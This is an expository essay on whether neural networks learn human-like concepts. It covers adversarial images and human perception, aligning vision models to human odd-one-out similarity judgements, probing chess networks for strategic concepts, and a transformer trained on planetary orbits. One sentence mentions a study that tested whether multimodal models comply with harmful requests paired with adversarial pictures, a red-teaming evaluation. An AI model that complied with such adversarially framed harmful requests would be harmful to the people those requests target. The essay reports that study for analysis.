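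A more serious limitation is that the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so Jo and Bengio's suspicion about shared surface statistics applies here too. A pattern that predicts "dog" throughout CIFAR-10 might come from dogs or from how people collected and shrank the photographs.

### Real patterns and artefacts

Later work suggests that adversarial changes exploit several things. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small predictive patterns entangled with meaningful features from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that such bugs exist, citing adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran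 that did not fool other networks and were useless for training a good classifier.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects the predictive patterns to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let "grue" mean green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to stay green. The best reason Goodman found for this was that people's practices already rely on "green". The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people's sense of similarity, which they can trust to some extent because it helped their ancestors survive.

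Networks don't have that history, and they may pick out features that seem as unnatural to people as grue. Buckner argues that this doesn't make the features unfit for science. Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on the inborn sense of similarity. Explanations based on these features might predict well but give nobody a feeling of understanding.

Buckner also warns that some of these features may be artefacts, patterns produced by the way an instrument processes its input. Examples include lens flare and the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of waves approximating a sharp edge, as in a Fourier transform, overshoots beside the edge. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the edge is but misrepresents how bright the picture is there. Because an artefact can be predictive and still lead to false conclusions, Buckner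 wants a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces.

Different network designs evidently pick up some of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the photographs relabelled by the fixed rule, and those that learned most from the photographs were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. It is therefore unlikely that all the features are quirks of one network, but networks trained in similar ways could also share an artefact.

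### How people respond to adversarial pictures

These patterns have some effect on people too. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made pictures to fool ten convolutional networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that imitated the blurring of the eye. They showed 38 people the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the added pattern upside down, which kept its size and texture the same but stopped it from fooling networks.

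Most people took part with more than one pair of categories, which gave 91 comparisons between the two versions. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the pattern the right way up. When neither label was correct, as when a viewer had to call an altered aeroplane a cat or a dog, people chose the label that the pattern favoured more often than chance. However, the changes were visible and generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

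Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. When pixel values changed by at most 2 steps out of 255, people's choices followed the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the alterations followed them 85.3% of the time. The human effect was reliable but tiny, so for practical purposes people do not use these features.

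Zhou and Firestone mostly studied a different kind of image, nonsense patterns that networks confidently label as familiar objects. Given a choice between the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time. They suggest that the network's answers are less alien than they seem. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier cannot make that distinction because it has to choose whichever label fits best.

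In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, people matched the network about 10% of the time, against 2% by chance. Agreement also depended on the alternative labels. Over ten pictures, it was 49.8% with random alternatives but 28.5% when the alternatives also suited the picture's visible features, with chance at 25%. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve a volcano, but a lighter or a table lamp also suits such a curve. People had mostly been guessing from a colour or a curve that fits many objects, while the network was over 99% confident in a single label.

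The point about clouds still holds despite this criticism. Someone with a deep concept of a raccoon can say that the doctors' animal looks like a skunk but isn't one, whereas a classifier that must choose between "raccoon" and "skunk" has no output that means this.

### Networks trained to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It works only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained this way and published up to 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary network reached 99.5% on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate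 than ordinary networks of the same design. One would expect this loss of accuracy if the invisible features are informative, although adversarial training may also reduce accuracy in other ways.

Newer and larger models are also more robust to changes that people can see. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, on pictures with coloured masks, noise and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point drop in the share of correct answers that became wrong after an alteration, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of only 3.2 points. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest share, 10.3%. Six people also sorted masked pictures into ten categories, and they stayed above 93% correct even under the heaviest masks. Most of the five networks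 compared with them often became much less accurate under even the lightest masks.

In models that combine pictures and language, an altered picture can affect more than the label the model gives it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether these models would comply with harmful requests paired with adversarial pictures, and whether warning them that a picture might be altered improved their captions.

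A network that completely resisted small changes might still not sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers did not. They took two classifiers at a time and gave each a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "container ship" for the other. A program then searched pictures from an image generator for ones that each classifier assigned to its own target. Sixty people chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 pictures.

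Each classifier agreed with individual people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A classifier that shared people's category boundaries would have agreed with them while its opponent was wrong, so the design did not force this result. The search looked for each classifier's weak points, and nobody can run a similar search on an individual person. But 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, greater robustness was not associated with closer agreement with people.

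Adversarial training controls a network's answers only on images close to the training photographs, so it can remove the panda error without giving the network a person's concept of a panda. The error is also weaker evidence against the network than it first seemed, because a predictive feature that people don't use is not necessarily spurious. Such a feature can still be superficial. A network that identified raccoons by a pattern in their fur that people can't see would be using real information about raccoons, but it would fail to recognize the animal once the doctors dyed it.

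## Which of three pictures is the odd one out

A classifier's label for a picture doesn't show which other pictures the classifier treats as similar. To study similarity, psychologists show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture (Lampinen and Greff, 2025, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*).

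The task doesn't depend on any particular set of labels, so researchers can use it with an image classifier, a network trained without labels, or a chatbot. But a system may make the same choices as people without sharing their concepts.

### From choices to a similarity space

The largest set of human choices covers the 1,854 everyday objects in a database called THINGS. Over 12,000 people made 4.7 million choices, which is only about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Researchers estimate the rest with a similarity space, which represents each object i by a list of numbers xᵢ. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists:

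Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … + xᵢₙxⱼₙ

The pair with the highest similarity belongs together, and the remaining object is the odd one out. Because people often disagree, the method also gives each pair a probability:

P(i and j belong together) = e^(Sᵢⱼ) / (e^(Sᵢⱼ) + e^(Sᵢₖ) + e^(Sⱼₖ))

The lists start random, and a program adjusts them to make people's choices more probable. It also pushes most of the numbers to zero and allows none below zero, so that a few properties describe each object. Researchers then name each dimension, for instance "food-related" or "round", by looking at the objects that score highest on it. For a network, they can use the activity in a late layer as the list and calculate the choices directly.

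A small invented example shows how a network might come to pick the cat.

| Picture | Mammal features | Sandy colours | Rough texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Starfish | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The dot products are

fox and cat: 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5

fox and starfish: 2 × 0 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7

cat and starfish: 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

The fox and the starfish are the most similar pair, so the cat is the odd one out, with a probability of e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵ + e¹), or 88%. If colour counted half as much, the similarity of the fox and the starfish would fall to 4, the other two similarities would not change, and the starfish would be the odd one out, with a probability of 72%. The network had information about mammals but gave too much weight to colour.

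### Retraining on human-like choices

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) made this kind of change to real networks in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in Nature. They could not retrain large networks directly on the human choices, because those choices cover too few pictures. A network would fit those pictures too closely and lose much of what it had learned before.

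They therefore first made a "teacher" from a large version of SigLIP, the picture-and-text transformer. They kept SigLIP's weights fixed and learned a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. They trained the transformation to match the estimated probabilities of people's choices, so the teacher also learned which triplets people disagree about. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, to preserve the fine distinctions in SigLIP's output. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.

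Next, the team sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations. They made ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities while keeping their weights close to the original values.

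To test the students, the team collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table gives the range of agreement across networks, in percent. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
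| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, an ordinary classifier scored 36.1% on triplets from three different categories, barely better than guessing. Classifiers did about as well as people when two pictures came from the same category, the distinction that training with labels teaches. After retraining, the students matched the majority's choice on the broadest triplets more often than individual people did. Their uncertainty also became more like people's, as they were less certain about triplets that people took longer to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored only about as high as the better vision models had before retraining, or slightly higher.

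One classifier had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which resembled them in texture, colour or background. Retraining moved lizards closer to other animals. The team also compared a retrained network with a control network that relied more on superficial stylistic features. When the two networks disagreed, every participant agreed with the retrained network more often than with the control.

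Retraining also improved performance on tasks other than judging similarity. The team tested four networks on ten collections of pictures, giving each network only one labelled example per category, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. Retraining also helped all the networks when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures did. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are evidence that the networks had learned more than how to imitate people's answers to one kind of question.

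### Where the mismatch came from

The teacher's improvement suggests that SigLIP already had much of the information needed to group things by kind. The transformation can only recombine numbers that SigLIP has computed from the picture, so if those numbers did not distinguish animals from plants, no choice of W could separate them. W contains over a million weights and might have partly memorized the THINGS objects, but the students also succeeded with new photographs and new people, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

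An even simpler transformation had worked earlier. For *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) asked people to rate how similar pairs of pictures were, then tried to predict the ratings from classifiers. The best classifier, VGG, accounted for 58% of the variation in the ratings for animals and 19% for furniture. Its representations lacked the clear clusters of related animals seen in people's ratings. Peterson and colleagues then gave each unit in the network's last hidden layer a single adjustable weight, like the weight on colour in the fox example. This raised the figures to 84% and 67%, although a control analysis gave 74% and 35%.

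The networks' original training probably explains much of the mismatch. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and training task had much larger effects. A classifier trained on separate labels is penalized as much for calling a lizard a fish as for calling it a leaf, so the labels contain no information about lizards having more in common with fish. The network that Saxe and colleagues used to model children's learning had this information, because it had to predict properties that several animals share, such as moving.

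Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied only the training task in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. Discriminative training teaches a network which label y goes with a picture x, and generative training teaches it which pictures are likely in the first place. The probability of a picture and its label together combines the two:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The researchers trained networks of the same design on the same data, with eleven mixtures of the two tasks, from purely discriminative to purely generative. They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and the conflict between shape and texture. Agreement with people was never highest at either extreme. This alone is weak evidence, since six peaks placed at random among eleven settings would all miss the two extremes about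 30% of the time. The peaks were often near an even mixture, which is better evidence. The training task clearly matters, but these benchmarks mostly concern how things look, so they can't show which mixture would best teach a network to group lizards with fish.

The students' success is weaker evidence than the teacher's about what networks had already learned. Retraining could change all of a student's weights, and it added information from human choices and from a teacher that had learned from text. The students may therefore have learned partly from retraining that lizards are animals.

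### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted one similarity space to the 4.7 million human choices and another to 20 million choices calculated from VGG-16. The human space had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70. Two raters judged whether each dimension was visual, such as "round", or semantic, such as "food-related", without knowing which space it came from. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, though the bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions.

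Mahner and colleagues found that some of the network's dimensions were less like human ones than they first appeared. They had used an image generator to make pictures that scored as high as possible on a given dimension, and the pictures fitted the names people had given the dimensions. But when they compared the network's dimensions with the human ones directly, some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's animal dimension, while some pictures of cages and mesh scored high. The researchers then removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

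This comparison may exaggerate the difference between human and machine vision. People had time to think about what the objects were, whereas the network's choices came directly from its activity while classifying pictures. Mahner and colleagues accept that people, too, may rely mainly on visual features when they first recognize an object.

Language models differ from people in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures, then fitted a 66-dimensional space to each model's choices. Both models had more semantic dimensions than people did. For example, they separated livestock from other animals but, unlike people, had no dimensions for red or black. In one triplet, people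 chose by the colour red, while the language model chose by whether the objects were protective. It is not surprising that ChatGPT-3.5 neglected colour, because it never saw the pictures, but Gemini did see them.

Even so, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with human ones, which Du and colleagues counted as a match. This standard is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Sorting 1,112 objects into 18 categories by their positions in each space gives better evidence of human-like structure. The sorting was 83.4% accurate with ChatGPT's space, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with the human one. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may use colour more as people do.

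Models' similarity ratings can closely match people's even when similarity has little to do with what defines a category. For *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned the ratings into eight-dimensional spaces and rotated these to fit the human space. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80.

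The researchers also used the spaces to predict how people who had learned ten categories of igneous rock would classify 120 photographs. They used a version of exemplar theory, which classifies each rock by its similarity to remembered examples. GPT-4o's space predicted people's answers better than the space built from human similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model gives a cleaner version of human perception. This is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which makes the human space noisy.

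But the named dimensions all describe how rocks look, whereas a rock is igneous because it formed from molten material. A system could match people's perceptual space perfectly without representing anything about how rocks form. Many people can also sort the photographs without knowing how the rocks formed. The match is therefore good evidence that the model shares people's superficial concepts of these rocks, but almost no evidence about deep ones.

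The retrained vision models go further, because they group a lizard with a fish even though the two look different. That doesn't show that the models represent what makes a lizard and a fish animals. Two people might agree about every triplet of animals even if one thinks a whale is a mammal because of its ancestry and the other because it produces milk. To find the difference, someone would have to ask them about a case where the two criteria give different answers.

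A fixed similarity space also gives each pair of pictures only one similarity, whatever the question. Gelman and Markman's four-year-olds, by contrast, relied on category more when asked about breathing than when asked about weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not take context into account. A photograph of the raccoon that the doctors altered would have a single position in such a space, probably near the skunks. A person who knew about the operation could group the animal with skunks when asked how it looks and with raccoons when asked what its young will be.

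## A chess network and the concepts of human players

We can't tell from people's odd-one-out choices which concepts they used, but chess players have named many of theirs. A knight outpost, for example, is a square deep in the opponent's half where a pawn protects the knight and enemy pawns cannot drive it away. Outposts occur on many squares and in many arrangements of pieces. A player with a deep concept of an outpost can recognize one in an unfamiliar position and infer that the knight will be hard to dislodge. A superficial version might cover only a few common arrangements of knight and pawns. Players also largely agree on examples. Experts chose the 1,500 positions in the Strategic Test Suite, which groups them by the strategic idea behind the best move.

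Chess networks can play well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games. The chess program Stockfish had estimated the chances of winning for every legal move in each position, and the network learned to predict these estimates. It chooses a move by comparing its predictions, without searching through possible continuations. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Memorizing whole positions therefore can't explain its success, but it might still rely on familiar arrangements of a few pieces.

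### Six concepts in a transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six of the suite's themes inside this network. They gave it each position together with its chosen move, recorded the activity in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and trained three kinds of probe on the recordings. The first probe looks for a list of weights v such that

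v · r₁ > v · r₀

where r₁ is the activity for any position with the concept and r₀ the activity for any position without it. A penalty keeps most of the weights close to zero. The second probe turns a similar weighted sum into a yes-or-no answer. Both read only the activity at the point in the input where the move appears. The third also reads the activity for every symbol in the description of the board. Guessing would give 50%.

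The first probe was about 80–85% accurate for the clearest concepts in layers 2 and 5, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become less human as it becomes better at chess. However, they compared layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones, so the fall in accuracy cannot show that representations become less human as skill increases.

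They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, so memorized openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from high-level games of this kind, 40 for each concept. The table gives the first probe's accuracy in percent.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
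|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 10–20% drop in Chess960. In the paper's results, the drops across all three probes range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

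### What a probe can read

A probe can miss a concept even when the layer contains everything needed to work it out. Suppose each side has one bishop left. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and players treat endings differently when the two bishops are on opposite colours. Let one number in a layer, a, be +1 if White's bishop is on light squares and −1 if it is on dark squares, and let another, b, do the same for Black's bishop. The bishops are on opposite colours when a and b differ. Suppose a probe computes w₁a + w₂b and classifies a position as "opposite" when the sum is above a cut-off. The sums for the two "opposite" cases average zero, as do those for the two "same" cases. No cut-off can therefore have both "opposite" cases above it and both "same" cases below it, so the probe classifies at most three of the four cases correctly.

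A more complex probe could multiply a by b and always be right. But then the probe itself would be computing the concept, and a complex enough probe could do that from the board alone. Researchers therefore usually keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network.

This comparison is especially important for Lomasov and colleagues, because some of their concepts can be inferred from the move alone. If a pawn moves from a2 to a4, the theme is probably the advance of the a, b or c pawns, and a probe could learn this without information about the rest of the board. The first probe did best on the three pawn themes and knight outposts, which go with particular kinds of move, and worse on centre control and open files, which many kinds of move can serve. This pattern is consistent with the probe relying on the move alone, but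 doesn't prove it. Lomasov and colleagues report no probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network, so the high scores in early layers may reflect the name of the move more than any knowledge of chess. The later fall in scores may mean only that later layers retain less information about that name.

To find out whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether its output changes. McGrath and colleagues (2021) explain why this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its own king from attack, for example, researchers can't move the queen out of danger to test the effect of "the queen can be captured" without also putting the king in check. They can change the network's activity directly instead, but this may produce a pattern that never occurs in real games.

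### Whether the network relies on memorized patterns

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop in Chess960 as evidence that the network memorized arrangements of pieces instead of learning principles. But probes trained on Chess960 positions did no better on other Chess960 positions than probes trained on standard chess, averaging 72.0% against 73.9%. If the network had represented an outpost quite differently in the two games, the probe trained on Chess960 should have had an advantage, although it also had fewer examples to learn from. Chess960 positions may simply be harder to classify, as Lomasov and colleagues suggest. The study had no human comparison. Strong players could try to identify the themes in both sets of positions without seeing the labels. If they also did worse in Chess960, the network's drop would be poor evidence of a superficial concept.

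A network's play in unfamiliar positions is more direct evidence. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another transformer of about the same size, though a much weaker player, on data without positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. It fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. Its knowledge of the rules also transferred to Chess960, where 99.4% of its moves were legal. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2% were Stockfish's top-ranked move.

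In full games, whether the transformer did worse at Chess960 than at standard chess depended on its opponents. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, it was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish calculates in the same way from any starting position. They could not control who played the network on Lichess, but if their explanation is right, the network relied on familiar positions about as much as its human opponents did.

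### Whether the probe missed human concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it could not have copied human concepts from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts in its neural network, without the search it uses during play. They defined each concept as a calculation on the board, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, or how Stockfish scores king safety. For most concepts, they trained the probes on about 100,000 positions, repeating this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. They also ran comparisons missing from the transformer study, using the raw input, an untrained network and random labels.

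Many concepts were hard to predict from the input or the untrained network. In the trained network, accuracy rose with depth and typically levelled off after about ten of the 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula to AlphaZero's evaluations, and its weights for knights, bishops, rooks and queens approached the values people conventionally give them after 128,000 training steps. Since no human game had influenced AlphaZero, some of these concepts must come from chess itself.

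A few concepts, including Stockfish's score for threats, became harder to read in later layers, as all six did in the transformer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or may have encoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. The first explanation would make sense for the transformer, which only has to estimate the chances of winning after a given move. Two moves with the same chances can have the same output even if one occupies an outpost and the other advances a pawn. A person who has settled on a move may likewise stop thinking about the reasons for it.

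But a network doesn't necessarily lose these concepts by its last layers. In an earlier and longer version of a study described below, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for themes from the same test suite in AlphaZero. In the late layers they examined, including those that lead to AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result, the vectors they found satisfied the test on 90–92% of new examples. The comparison with the transformer isn't exact. AlphaZero keeps separate numbers for every square, and in one of these layers the method could use all 16,384 of them. The first two probes in the transformer read only 1,024 numbers at a single point. The third reads the whole board, but it gives each symbol one weight, so it can't detect one feature on one square and a different feature on another.

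Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero used the concepts, by pushing its activity along a concept's vector. This improved its performance on puzzles with that theme, and the vectors that had done best on new examples helped most. The same test on the transformer would show whether it uses its early representations of outposts. To find out whether the concepts survive in its later layers, researchers would need probes that read every square separately, with random labels to check that the probes are reading the concepts from the network rather than computing them.

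Later studies suggest that such a search could succeed. *Chessformer* (2026) broke the activity of Maia-3, a transformer that represents each square separately, into simpler features. Many of these corresponded to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others. Some features looked meaningless until the researchers traced them to individual squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) checked features of a much stronger transformer against explicit rules about the board, and three human players rated how consistent the features were.

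### Concepts taught to grandmasters

The later layers might also hold useful concepts that people lack. Low scores on six human themes cannot establish this, because a layer of noise would also score low. Establishing it requires finding such a concept and showing that it helps a player choose good moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) attempted this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

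They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and zₜ⁻ its activity in a worse one. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred line has more of.

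Many of these vectors fit only one position or repeat a known idea. To remove them, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts that they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games.

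Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
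| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king, then retreated it to that square. In one continuation, the weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

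Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Given this mix of rises and falls, treating the 13 concepts as the sample gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not just luck, but the concepts may not have caused it. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they doubt that such experienced players needed prompting to look for unusual ideas.

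They had a control for this when they taught early versions of AlphaZero: training those versions on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved them much less. The experiment with grandmasters had no such control. A second group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then take the same final test. If the first group did better, that would be good evidence that people can learn particular concepts from a machine. By contrast, nobody has taught people to use the invisible patterns that help image classifiers.

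## A model trained to predict planetary orbits

A chess player can point to an outpost on the board, but someone watching a planet sees only its position at various times, not the force that holds it in orbit. Force is a theoretical concept, meaning that it refers to something people cannot observe but accept because it explains what they do observe, much as the hidden nature they attribute to a raccoon explains its looks. Researchers can therefore use orbits to test whether a network that learns to predict observations also acquires the concept that explains them.

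### An ellipse and a force

Johannes Kepler announced in 1609 that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Let a be half the length of the ellipse, and let e, the eccentricity, measure how elongated it is. When the planet has moved through an angle θ from its closest point to the Sun, its distance from the Sun is

r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ)

With Kepler's rule for how a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, this predicts where the planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, instead gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

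F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The ellipses follow from this law, but it also covers things that do not orbit. The Moon circles the Earth at a distance r of 384,000 kilometres in a time T of 27.3 days, so it accelerates towards the Earth at 4π²r/T², or 0.00272 metres per second squared. An apple is about 60 times closer to the Earth's centre. Its acceleration should therefore be 60² = 3,600 times greater, or 9.8 metres per second squared, which is how fast apples do accelerate when they fall. An ellipse fitted to the Moon's path, however exactly, has no consequences for apples.

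Kepler's ellipse does more than summarize appearances. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a device that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through past sky positions. The other calculates the positions of Earth and Mars on their orbits, then the direction from Earth to Mars. The orbits explain the sky positions, and gravitational force explains the orbits, so a network could learn the orbits and still lack the concept of force.

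### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' pull on one another. Each system supplied a sequence of 1,000 observations, either a week or six months apart, and the transformer learned to predict the next position. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave the transformer a separate symbol for each bin instead of numerical coordinates.

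The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on new solar systems. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small amount of data for a new task. They supplied the true force on the planets of our own solar system at 1% of the points and had the network predict the rest. They scaled the forces so that the strongest force on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct force always points at the Sun and shrinks with the square of the distance, so the task should have been easy for a network that already represented gravity, but the network did poorly.

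For a larger collection of 10,000 systems, the network learned to predict only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to its predictions, a method in which a program searches for a formula that fits. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The first formula does not include distance. By contrast, a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when it is fitted to noise, so a more cautious reading is that the network's predictions follow no simple law.

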